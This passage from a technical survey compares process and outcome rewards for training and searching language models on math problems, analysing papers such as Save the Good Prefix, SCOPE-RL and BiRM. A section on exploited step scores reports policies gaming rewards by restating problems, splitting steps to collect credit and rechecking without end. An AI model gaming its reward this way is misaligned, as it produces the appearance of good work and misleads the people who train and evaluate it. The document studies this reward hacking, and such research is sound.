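Search helped most when the sample budget was small. Its reported advantage is probably slightly inflated, because Yu and colleagues tried several beam sizes and reported the best result for each budget.

Search doesn't always beat ranking finished solutions. In early experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to select candidates after every step instead of at the end, and the share of wrong final answers rose by one to two percentage points.

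### Adding progress to the search

Setlur and colleagues ran beam search on MATH problems using Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They scored each candidate by its value under the policy plus a multiple of its progress under a prover. The search was 8 to 10 percent more accurate than a baseline in which the policy wrote up to 128 complete solutions and an outcome reward model chose among them. In their summary, they report that the search also used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently, but in their results section they give factors of 5 for the largest model and 10 for the other two.

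The baseline uses neither search nor progress, so this comparison changes two things at once. A comparison with beam search by value alone better isolates the effect of progress. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the paper reports that adding progress made the search eight times as efficient. It also made the search more likely to find at least one right answer, which supports the paper's claim that progress keeps a wider range of approaches in the search.

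Provers of middling strength worked best. For the smallest model, Setlur and colleagues built provers that count as successful if any of $K$ attempts reaches the right answer. The prover with $K=4$ beat those with $K=2$ and $K=32$ at every search budget. They also tried the three Gemma models as provers for one another:

| Model doing the search | Best of the three provers |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 9 billion |
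| 9 billion | 27 billion |
| 27 billion | 9 billion |

The last row is the paper's evidence that a weaker prover can help a stronger policy. The test is limited because the only larger alternative to the 9-billion-parameter prover was the 27-billion-parameter policy itself. The benefit may come from using a different model as the prover rather than a weaker one.

These experiments scored only final answers, so they don't show whether searching by progress let more invalid steps through.

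#### Continuing from the valid part of a failed solution

A more recent experiment suggests that the valid opening of a wrong solution is worth keeping. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. They cut each wrong solution just before the first step that a reward model marked as invalid, then generated 32 continuations from each cut. On eight problems where all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one continuation reached the right answer.

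They conclude that the solver often had the knowledge it needed but went off course. But the extra attempts could explain much of this result. A problem with 32 failed solutions gets up to $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ continuations. A solver with a 0.3 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail 32 times in a row about 91 percent of the time, yet succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 95 percent of the time. A fair comparison would give the solver 1,024 fresh attempts from the problem alone.

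### Training on final answers

Uesato and colleagues ran the earliest careful comparison of policies trained on final answers and on step scores. They trained in rounds. In each round, the policy sampled many candidates for each problem, the researchers kept the ones the reward favoured, and they fine-tuned the policy on those. They used three rules for what to keep:

- *Final answer*: solutions that reach the right answer.
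- *Outcome model*: the solution that an outcome-trained reward model scores highest.
- *Process model*: at each step, the candidate that a reward model trained on human labels scores highest.

Some policies started as a general language model prompted with five examples, and others were first fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions. At test time, either majority voting or a reward model picked one of 96 solutions. Two raters then checked the steps of 200 solutions with right answers from each system. In the table, the low end of the range is the share of solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end is the share in which at least one did.

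| Starting point | Training reward | Final choice | Right answers with an invalid step (range) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | final answer | majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Prompted | final answer | outcome model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Prompted | outcome model | outcome model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Worked solutions | none | majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
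| Worked solutions | final answer | majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Worked solutions | none | outcome model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Worked solutions | final answer | outcome model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Worked solutions | outcome model | outcome model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Worked solutions | none | process model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Worked solutions | process model | process model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

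Uesato and colleagues summarise their results by comparing how often right-answer solutions contained invalid steps. They give 12.4 percent as the best figure for training directly on final answers, and 3.8 percent for their best process-based method. But the two systems had different starting points, and the table includes a lower figure for training on final answers. That figure, 3.7 percent, came from a policy that was first trained on worked solutions and then on final answers, with the outcome model selecting the final solution.

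For policies that began with worked solutions, the training reward made little difference to validity. When a reward model chose the final solution, all five rates of reasoning errors were between 3.4 and 4.4 percent, and 3.8 percent of 200 solutions is only seven or eight. The method for choosing the final solution mattered far more. For the policy trained on final answers, replacing majority voting with the outcome model cut the error rate from 12.1 to 3.7 percent without changing the policy.

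The training reward seems to matter more for policies that began with prompting. Training them on the outcome model's scores instead of final answers lowered the rate from 12.4 to 5.5 percent, but this apparent improvement depends on steps that only one rater rejected. If an error counts only when both raters found it, the rate rises from 2.1 to 2.6 percent.

One of the published examples suggests why raters might disagree. A man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The policy trained on final answers correctly computes $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $6 \times 2 = 12$, but it also writes nonsensical sentences, saying that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

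#### Newer models trained on final answers

Later evidence on validity is mixed. Wen and colleagues, using a language model as judge, found that training on final answers made fully correct reasoning more common. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on final answers with GRPO, using two sets of problems. They had judges label individual steps and saw much smaller changes.

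| Model | Accuracy | Useful steps | Position of first error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% | 54.8% | 0.665 | 5,727 |
| Trained on DAPO-Math | 55.8% | 56.8% | 0.606 | 6,936 |
| Trained on Big-Math | 53.6% | 59.7% | 0.656 | 8,228 |

Accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points, while the share of useful steps rose by only 2 to 5. After training, solutions were 21 to 44 percent longer, and the first error came slightly earlier relative to the solution's length.

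These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. A policy that succeeds more often can write a larger number of fully correct solutions even if its average solution contains nearly the same mix of steps. "Useful" is also narrower than "valid", because the judges rated correct but repetitive steps as low in value.

#### Flawed right answers as training examples

When a trainer keeps every solution with a right answer, the policy also learns from solutions with invalid steps. Uesato and colleagues noticed this with the prompted policies, whose early right-answer solutions contained many such steps. They therefore discarded the old solutions after each round and restarted fine-tuning from the original language model. For policies that began with worked solutions, they added new examples to the old ones.

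Discarding old training examples can lower the share that contain an unjustified step, as the running example shows. Suppose the first solver makes 100 attempts, half through the valid step A and half through the unjustified leap B. It gets 15 right answers through A and 30 through B, so two-thirds of its training examples contain the leap. If it later learns to finish the calculation after A 90 percent of the time, 100 new attempts split the same way give 45 right answers through A and 30 through B, and the share with the leap falls to 40 percent. If the trainer also keeps the old examples, there are 60 examples of each kind and the share is 50 percent.

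The flawed examples may still help at first. A solver that rarely succeeds has few right answers with valid reasoning to learn from, and it can learn useful calculations or how to present an answer from flawed ones. Uesato and colleagues did not compare keeping and discarding old solutions for the same policy, so their results don't show how large either effect is.

### Training on progress

Setlur and colleagues also used progress as a reward in reinforcement learning, with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. Adding progress to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 percent. The smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many training iterations. This count excludes the rollouts needed to train the reward model that predicts progress.

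The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies. It stayed fixed during training, and within a few updates each policy was stronger than the prover. The 9-billion-parameter policy did better with this prover than with a 9-billion-parameter one, which is better evidence for weak provers than the search result. Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover during training would help further, but they could not test this.

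Rewarding progress also left the smaller policy with more varied solutions. Each policy generated up to 128 solutions per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right. By this measure, the policy trained with progress rewards stayed more than 7 percent ahead of the one trained on outcomes alone. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-only policy did worse than the model had done before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar.

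As in the search experiments, the researchers scored only final answers. The gains show that progress is a useful training signal, but they could have come from valid steps, invalid steps or both.

### How policies exploited step scores

A policy can raise its reward by writing text that scores well without getting closer to an answer. This has happened with scores based on rollouts, on validity and on a judge's checklist.

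#### Restating the problem

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's raw value instead of progress, policies in multiple training runs learned to begin by rephrasing the problem. The labels for this reward came from rollouts.

According to the paper's main text, such policies only rephrased the question and failed to solve it, but the four published examples are less extreme. In each, the policy restates the problem and then begins a solution. One correctly gives the sum of five consecutive integers as $5n + 10$. Another tries to count the four-person committees in a club of 25 and gets 104,005, when the answer is 12,650. The examples show needless restating and some bad arithmetic, but not how much the restating contributed to the policies' failures.

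#### Splitting steps

*Save the Good Prefix* first tried rewarding all the text before the first invalid step in a wrong solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained on rollout labels that a judge had confirmed, located that step. The policy marked its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the average number of steps rose sharply during training.

The policy increased its reward by splitting large steps into small ones. Suppose a step contains three correct calculations followed by a mistake. As a single step, it is invalid and earns nothing. If the policy writes it as four steps, the first three are valid and earn a reward, although the mathematics is the same. This works even if the reward model makes no mistakes, because the policy is exploiting the definition of a step.

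Liu, Yu and colleagues countered this by not rewarding the last part of the valid text, a stretch as long as the problem statement. Small steps just before the error then mostly earned no reward, and the policy wrote far fewer steps. This length worked well in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it may not suit other settings.

#### Checking without end

A third failure comes from rewarding signs of careful work. In the existing method *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model scores each solution against a checklist, and the total becomes the reward for the whole solution. Xie and colleagues, who counted the wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions that reached the right answer, trained a model with this method. On AIME 2025, 48.1 percent of its solutions kept rewriting and rechecking earlier steps, often without finishing. A checklist that gives credit for checking rewards the model for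 checking again even when nothing is wrong.

### Rewarding valid steps and right answers together

Three methods from 2026 combine the two properties. They differ most in how they treat a right answer that contains an invalid step.

#### Credit for the valid part of a wrong solution

VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, leaves the reward for right answers unchanged, so every part of a solution with a right answer gets a credit of 1, including any invalid steps. In a solution with a wrong answer, the text before the first invalid step gets 0.5, except for the unrewarded section at the end of that text. The first invalid step and everything after it get 0. Training then subtracts the group average from these credits.

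In the running example, the first solver reaches the right answer from A 30 percent of the time and abandons the calculation otherwise. If A lies in the rewarded part of those failed solutions, its average credit is

$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

B gets full credit in the 60 percent of cases where the answer is right. If the reward model detects the leap, B gets no credit in the other 40 percent, so its average is 0.60. VPPO therefore slightly favours the valid step, although the solver is half as likely to succeed from it. It would favour B if the partial credit were below about 0.43.

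Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and compared VPPO with three other rewards. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics collections, with 16 solutions per problem.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Right answer, mixed with the average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Right answer, with partial credit for the share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
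| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points over rewarding right answers alone. Averaging the step scores into the reward lowered accuracy for all three models, so a reward model that locates errors well can still be harmful when training uses its raw scores. Both of the other methods apply one reward to the whole solution, so an error gets the same credit as the sound steps before it.

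A theorem in the same work suggests that the benefit could be much larger on hard problems. It applies to a tree of reasoning steps with $H$ levels in which few paths are correct. Learning from final answers alone takes on the order of $2^H/H$ samples or more, while rewarding valid prefixes takes at most about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the path can be learned one level at a time instead of found all at once by chance. For this to work, the reward must pick out branches that lead to an answer. In the Game of 24, many valid steps do not, so rewarding valid prefixes would often reinforce dead ends.

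The main results measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether VPPO reduces invalid steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Its reward provides no direct incentive to remove those steps.

#### Quality scores for right answers only

SCOPE-RL instead rewards good steps only when the final answer is right. It applies this reward after a first stage that helps the policy with hard problems. If fewer than four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the trainer adds a series of simpler questions leading up to it. The policy earns partial credit for answering these correctly in order, and credit for the main answer only if all the earlier answers are right. Another model writes the questions in advance, and the policy never sees their answers.

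In the second stage, a wrong answer earns 0. For a right answer, a language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is

$$S_u \times \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \ln(N+1)},$$

where $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share with each of the four unwanted labels, $\lambda_k$ is a penalty weight below 1, $N$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ controls the preference for shorter solutions.

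Under this formula, a correct answer reached through a flawed step still gets some reward, and a single error lowers the reward less in a longer solution. Suppose the judge rates all four steps through A as useful, while the route through B has one invalid step and one useful step. Ignoring the length factor, A earns $0.30 \times 1 = 0.30$ on average and B earns $0.60 \times 0.5 \times (1-\lambda/2)$, which is below 0.30 for any positive $\lambda$. If B has three useful steps instead of one, it earns $0.60 \times 0.75 \times (1-\lambda/4)$, which is at least 0.33 for any allowed $\lambda$, so the invalid route earns more than A even though the judge caught the error.

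Liu, Xu and colleagues measured each stage separately.

| Training data | Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Position of first error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | final answers | 55.8% | 56.8% | 0.606 | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | first stage | 65.9% | 60.7% | 0.638 | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math | both stages | 66.4% | 64.5% | 0.703 | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | final answers | 53.6% | 59.7% | 0.656 | 8,228 |
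| Big-Math | first stage | 62.4% | 61.9% | 0.666 | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | both stages | 64.8% | 66.5% | 0.738 | 5,994 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage, which adds more answers to check without evaluating the reasoning between them. The second stage added only 0.5 points with one set of problems and 2.4 with the other. It mainly raised the share of useful steps and made the first error come later.

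Those improvements are partly to be expected, because the policy was trained on nearly the same quantity that the researchers later measured. The evaluation used different judges and prompts from the training, but the same five categories. When the researchers removed the penalties for all four unwanted labels, the first error came even later, at 0.751, while accuracy fell to 60.9 percent, so the penalties don't explain the delay in the first error.

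Three experts provided a more independent check by comparing 200 pairs of solutions that reached the right answer, one from SCOPE-RL and one from a model trained on final answers alone. They preferred SCOPE-RL for conciseness in 72 percent of cases and for logical coherence in 59.5 percent. SCOPE-RL's lead was smallest on coherence, the closest of their criteria to validity.

#### Separate rewards for separate steps

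Xie and colleagues kept the checklist from *Rubrics as Rewards* but attached its scores to individual steps. They had GPT-5 solve each training problem several times, then compare its right and wrong solutions and write a checklist for that problem. The items describe good standard steps, likely mistakes, and extras that earn a bonus, such as checking a result another way.

During training, a judge decides which items a solution meets and which step each one concerns. The trainer adds up the scores for each step, compares them with the scores for the same-numbered step in other solutions, and adds the result to the usual reward for the final answer. A sound step in a failed solution can therefore get more credit than the error that follows it, and an invalid step in a solution that reaches the right answer can get less than the steps around it. The comparison is rough, because the third steps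 of two solutions may do very different things.

This raised average accuracy across six mathematics collections by 3.57 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points for Qwen3-32B, compared with the original checklist method. The share of AIME 2025 solutions stuck in repeated checking fell from 48.1 to 26.5 percent. Xie and colleagues argue that leaving the checklist scores out of the average used for final answers removes any incentive to game them. But the trainer still adds those scores to the total, so a policy can gain when one attempt meets more checklist items than its others.

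To measure validity, the researchers counted the AIME 2025 solutions that had a right answer and no wrong steps. The share rose from 34.5 percent with the original checklist method to 46.7 percent with their new method. The difference is about four solutions if they used one solution for each of the 30 problems, as in their count for the untrained model. They also report that every right answer from the new method had only correct steps. But the same was true of the untrained model's four right answers on these problems, so the rise could come entirely from solving more problems.

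## Methods that combine the labels or recover validity from outcomes

Rollouts need no annotators, but they measure a step's value rather than its validity. Several methods try to use rollouts or final answers to assess validity as well. Each has to get its information about validity from a judge, from steps that people have labelled, or from an assumption about how errors affect success.

A flawed positive (a right answer reached through an invalid step) is a good test of that source because the outcome doesn't reveal the error. Suppose the first solver in the running example writes step B, the unjustified leap from two terms, and then a right answer that follows from it. The table shows what each method would probably do with B.

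| Method | Source of information about validity | Probable treatment of B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep solutions on which rollouts and a judge agree | a judge | solution dropped if the judge catches B, otherwise B counts as valid |
| Keep steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree | an assumption about how completers fail | counts as valid |
| Discount rollouts that repair the step, then refine the labels | a judge, then an assumption about the reward model's confidence | counts as valid |
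| Rescale success rates by problem difficulty | an assumption about right answers and difficulty | counts as valid |
| Compare success after the step with success from the problem alone | a human calibration set | counts as valid |
| Predict correctness and value separately | a judge, for one of the two outputs | low correctness score if the judge catches B, but a high value score |
| Infer the first error from final answers | an assumption that errors lead to wrong answers | counts as valid |
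| Infer the first error from a language model's probabilities | the model itself, acting as a judge | counts as invalid if the model finds the leap implausible |

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which rollouts and a judge agreed about the first error, which were about 40 percent of their data. A reward model trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three models hardly differed in best-of-8.

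For a solution that survives filtering, the hard rollout labels and the judge's labels are identical, because both methods accept every step before the same point and stop there. Training on these solutions therefore means training on the judge's labels, and the rollouts serve only to select the solutions. The result shows that 60 percent of what the judge labeled could be discarded with little loss.

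This also helps to explain a second finding. Zhang and colleagues filtered a larger set of 3 million samples down to 1.5 million and trained models on hard and soft labels. Before filtering, the two kinds of label produced about equally good models, but afterwards hard labels produced much better ones. They think noise had hidden the difference. Soft labels also bring the chance of reaching the right answer back into the data. A valid step from which one rollout in eight succeeds gets a soft label of 0.125, even though the judge accepts it and its hard label is positive.

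The filter almost never adds a flawed positive to the training data with its error marked. At least one of eight rollouts from step B succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the rollouts almost always label B as valid. If the judge catches the leap, the two labels disagree and the filter drops the solution. If the judge misses it, the labels agree and B enters the training data as valid. Anything the reward model learns about such errors must therefore carry over from errors after which all eight rollouts failed.

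Some of it evidently carries over to errors in general. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge scored 61.2 when prompted directly. The released model had 1.5 million training samples, so the filter isn't the only likely cause.

#### A weak and a strong completer

In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues replace the judge with a second completer. They give each step one hard label using a weak completer and another using a strong one, and keep the step only if the labels match. They reason that weak and strong completers tend to make opposite mistakes, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right.

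If the strong completer succeeds wherever the weak one does, a kept step counts as valid when the weak completer can reach the right answer from it, and as invalid when the strong one can't. Steps from which only the strong completer succeeds are dropped, including the one that wrongly factored 133 as 13 × 10.

On steps from 50 PRM800K problems, the weak completer's labels matched the human ones 78.2 percent of the time and the strong one's 83.4 percent. After filtering, 94.1 percent of the labels matched. These figures also reveal how much survived, if all three cover the same steps. Let $x$ be the share of steps that both completers label correctly and $y$ the share that both get wrong. With only two possible labels, the completers agree on exactly these steps, and their accuracies add up to $1 + x - y$. So

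$$x - y = 0.616, \qquad \frac{x}{x+y} = 0.941,$$

which gives $x + y \approx 0.70$. The filter kept about 70 percent of the steps, and about 4 percent of all steps survived with a wrong label. If the two completers made their mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on 3.6 percent, so there is little sign here of shared mistakes.

The two completers should be expected to make the same mistake on flawed positives. The first solver and the better calculator both usually reach the right answer from B, so both label it valid and it is kept. The method assumes that an error will keep at least the weak completer from reaching the right answer, but both can still reach it if the error is harmless or they guess luckily. Wang and colleagues reduce one source of luck by rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones, so a model can't pick the right option by chance.

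They report that about 5,000 filtered samples did very well compared with 300,000 ordinary rollout-labelled ones, and took a forty-fifth of the computing time to produce. But the published reward model started from one already trained on about 600,000 solutions labelled by final answer, so the 5,000 samples were only the last stage of training. Training also repeated examples with invalid steps, which are scarce in such data.

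### Correcting the labels

Filtering wastes the solutions on which labels conflict. Xie and colleagues, whose noise-aware method discounts rollouts that repair a step, try to correct the labels instead. They used 128,000 solutions, containing about a million steps, and hard labels from eight rollouts per step. Their method has two stages:

1. A judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) identifies the rollouts that repair the step, and these count as failures.
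2. A reward model trained on these labels then scores every step. Where its score $r$ differs from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label. The researchers train a new model on the revised labels and repeat.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors located | Correct OlympiadBench solutions cleared | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout labels | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
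| After discounting repairs | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| After refinement as well | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 75.9% |

The middle F1 may be too low, because the rates published for that model imply an average of about 47. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from each of the two stages. The best-of-8 figures cover four collections, on which majority voting scored 75.8 percent, so the model only matched voting even though it had become much better at finding errors.

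The first stage corrects some labels but makes others wrong. With the completer used for these labels, agreement with human labels rose from 66.5 to 69.3 percent and F1 from 0.671 to 0.729. If F1 measures how well the labels identify invalid steps, as assumed in the earlier estimates, these figures imply that for every 100 steps, the judge's corrections caught about seven more invalid steps and wrongly rejected about four more valid ones.

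The second stage is meant mainly to correct the labels of valid steps from which the completer couldn't reach the right answer. It assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong when a reward model's score differs greatly from it. This is reasonable when the rollouts failed by chance. After step A, all eight rollouts fail about 6 percent of the time. A reward model trained on many similar steps labelled valid might score this one 0.9, and the label would change from 0 to 0.9.

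However, in this stage the model located more errors but did not clear a larger share of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Perhaps refinement extends the judge's corrections to similar errors that the judge missed. For example, if the judge caught only some sign errors, a model trained on the mixture of corrected and uncorrected labels could lower the labels of the rest.

Neither stage would catch B. A rollout that uses the guessed pattern and reaches the right answer never corrects the guess, so the judge has nothing to discount. Nearly every such leap that leads to right answers is then labelled valid, and the reward model learns to score these leaps highly. Its scores agree with the labels, so no revision is triggered. Refinement can average out random labelling mistakes, but the reward model still learns systematic mistakes like this one.

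### Adjusting success rates for difficulty

Rollouts fail more often on hard problems, whether or not the steps are valid. *SCAN*, by Ding and colleagues, corrects for this by dividing the success rate after a step, $c_t$, by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, $SC$:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\, 1\right).$$

Their method applies this rescaled soft label only to the two steps before the first step from which every rollout fails, because using rollouts to locate an error tends to place it slightly too late. Earlier steps get ordinary hard labels.

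For the first solver, whose starting value is 0.45, the rescaled label is $0.30/0.45 \approx 0.67$ for A and 1 for both B and C. For the better calculator, which starts at 0.75, A and C get 1 and B gets 0.8. This improves on the raw rate, because a restatement such as C gets 1 however hard the problem is. But the labels for A and B still depend on the completer, and the first solver's labels still rank the invalid step, B, above the valid one, A.

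Rescaling also can't help when all eight rollouts fail, because the rescaled score is still zero. On a problem with a success rate of 0.05, all eight fail after about two-thirds of valid steps that leave the rate unchanged. Ding and colleagues therefore use only problems that the completer solves fairly often.

Ding and colleagues run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. They add solutions with right answers to the training data as entirely correct, provided the completer usually solves the problem. They accept that some of these solutions contain errors, but say that checking every step would take too much computation. Checking would find few of these errors anyway, because rollouts tend to succeed even after them. The method assumes that right answers to fairly easy problems come from valid steps, which is often true for such problems but much less often for olympiad problems.

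*SCAN* reports that ProcessBench F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia and colleagues list the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to find errors without further training, so the baseline in *SCAN* probably isn't a model trained on ordinary rollout labels. They also reran the *SCAN* procedure on solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset, with a different completer model, and got 29.1, compared with 27.8 for ordinary labels. The choice of problems, solutions and completer may account for more of the original gain than the rescaling does.

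#### A threshold set with human labels

Sun and colleagues turn almost the same ratio into a yes-or-no label. They divide the estimated chance of success after a step by the chance from the problem alone, call the result the step's *contribution*, and label the step valid if it exceeds 0.5. They chose 0.5 after comparing contributions with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K and checking a random sample by hand. They also report that almost any threshold between 0 and 1 separated valid from invalid steps better than the usual rule, which accepts a step if any attempt continuing from it succeeds, so the human labels may have mattered little.

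The threshold catches some repairable errors that hard labels miss. If an error lowers a solver's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.20, at least one of eight rollouts still succeeds about 83 percent of the time, so a hard label usually accepts the error. The threshold rejects it because its contribution is only 0.22. Milder errors still pass, such as the false claim in the class-mean problem, which lowered the estimated value from 0.875 to 0.5 and so has a contribution of 0.57.

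Because a contribution reflects all the steps so far, good early work can hide a later error. Suppose four valid steps raise a solver's chance of reaching the right answer from 0.20 to 0.80, and an error then cuts it to 0.30. Progress is $-0.50$, but the contribution is 1.5, so the error is labelled valid. For the first solver, B has a contribution of $0.60/0.45 \approx 1.33$ and passes easily. Since A's contribution is 0.67, no threshold could reject B and keep A.

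Sun and colleagues weighted rollouts by probability to make these estimates less noisy. As printed, their formula uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is larger for less probable text, so it gives unlikely rollouts more weight.

Their dataset has only 50,000 labelled steps, but in best-of-128 on MATH problems, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model writing the solutions, the reward model trained on it chose a right answer 38.0 percent of the time. That compares with 35.8 percent for one trained on PRM800K and 34.6 percent for one trained on Math-Shepherd. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the reward model trained on PRM800K did better once its training used more than 500,000 steps. These tests score final answers, so they don't show that the labels track validity better than human ones.

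### Predicting correctness and value separately

All the methods so far produce one number per step, which is used as a measure of validity even when it comes from success rates. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, BiRM, with two outputs. The first predicts whether each step is correct, using DeepSeek-V3's judgments as training labels, and the second estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, using labels from rollouts or final answers. The design follows A\*, the search algorithm that adds the length of the path so far to an estimate of the length remaining.

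To rank partial solutions, Chen and colleagues combine the correctness scores of all the steps so far into one number, $g$, and add a multiple of the estimated value, $h$:

$$f = g + \beta h.$$

Suppose the correctness scores are 0.95 for A and 0.20 for B, and the values are 0.30 and 0.60 as before. A scores $0.95 + 0.30\beta$ and B scores $0.20 + 0.60\beta$, so the search picks B, the invalid step, when $\beta$ is above 2.5. The weight $\beta$ sets how much validity a user will give up for a better chance of success, as the penalty for invalid steps did in policy training.

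The combination beat either output alone. The table gives accuracy averaged over best-of-128, best-of-256 and best-of-512 on three collections. The same kind of base model wrote and scored the solutions.

| Base model | Majority voting | Correctness only | Rollout value only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
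| Llama3.1-8B | 46.4% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

BiRM's average lead over correctness alone is between 1.1 and 2.6 points. The larger gains that Chen and colleagues emphasise come from particular settings. For example, on MATH problems with 512 samples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.4 percent with both outputs and 58.4 percent with correctness alone. As the number of samples grew, the correctness-only model got worse, while BiRM improved slightly. In beam search with 100 samples, BiRM beat the correctness model by 3.8 points and an outcome-trained model by 5.0.

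They also tested error detection on PRMBench, a benchmark for models that score steps. The correctness model was better at finding errors early in a solution, and the value model was better later on. BiRM beat both throughout. A plausible reason for the difference between the first two is that a solution can still reach the right answer in many ways after an early error, so its value falls little, whereas a late error leaves fewer chances to correct it.

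On a flawed positive, the model should give a high value score and, if the judge's labels have trained it to mark down such leaps, a low correctness score at B. Adding the two scores hides this difference, but the separate scores can still be used to find flawed positives. The best-of-N tests give no credit for finding them, because they count a flawed positive as a success.

### Locating the first error without step labels

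#### From final answers

Jia and colleagues treat the problem as one of finding the bad item in a batch when only the batch has a label. A solution is the batch and its prefixes are the items. They assume that a solution has a right answer exactly when none of its prefixes contains an error. A model gives each prefix $t$ a probability $p_t$ of containing an error, and training adjusts these so that their weighted average predicts whether the final answer is wrong:

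$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The formula gives more weight to the prefixes that look worst. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.60, while the formula gives 0.71 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the result approaches the highest probability, 0.9.

Using only the highest probability would match the assumption best, but it failed in a trial. The last prefix contains the final answer, so the model learned to evaluate that prefix and gave all the earlier ones the same uninformative score. Softer weights make every prefix contribute. At $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the main experiments, no prefix can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

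Jia and colleagues prove that with a small enough $\alpha$, the best possible model labels every prefix correctly. The proof also requires that, for some fixed $M$, solutions passing through any set of valid prefixes end wrongly at most $M$ times as often as they end correctly, so the solver has at least a $1/(1+M)$ chance of success from valid prefixes. Together with the main assumption, this means that a prefix has some chance of success exactly when it is valid.

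Flawed positives violate the second half of that assumption, but the theorem can still apply to a different property. A prefix is *hopeless* if no solution that continues from it reaches the right answer. A solution with a right answer contains no hopeless prefix, while one with a wrong answer contains at least one, because the complete solution counts as a prefix. Hopelessness therefore satisfies the main assumption even when validity doesn't. If all other prefixes keep a reasonable chance of success, the best possible model learns to identify the hopeless ones. Its labels then match the hard labels produced by unlimited rollouts from the model that wrote the training solutions. Step B leads to a right answer 60 percent of the time, so the ideal model would accept it.

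In practice the method still did better than training on rollout labels. Jia and colleagues trained a model on Math-Shepherd's solutions, using only their final answers as supervision, and it reached an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a model trained on the rollout labels for the same solutions. They chose $\alpha$ from 20 values by testing on the human-labelled MATH part of ProcessBench, without using the other three parts, so the method relies on a small amount of human-labelled data as well as the assumption.

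In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues came close to the results of full step supervision without using final answers. They labelled 30,000 solutions from PRM800K by whether people had found any error in them, to remove the noise from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The result suggests that a model can work out where an error is from a label that only indicates whether there is one, which final answers often don't reveal.

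#### From a language model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues don't use final answers, so a right answer doesn't count in a flawed step's favour. To score a step as the possible first error, they multiply the probabilities that a language model gives to a plus after each earlier step and a minus after the step itself.

Suppose a model gives a plus to three successive steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The first error is at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, and at step 3 with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.054$. The probability of no error is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.216$. Step 2 is therefore the most likely location of the first error.

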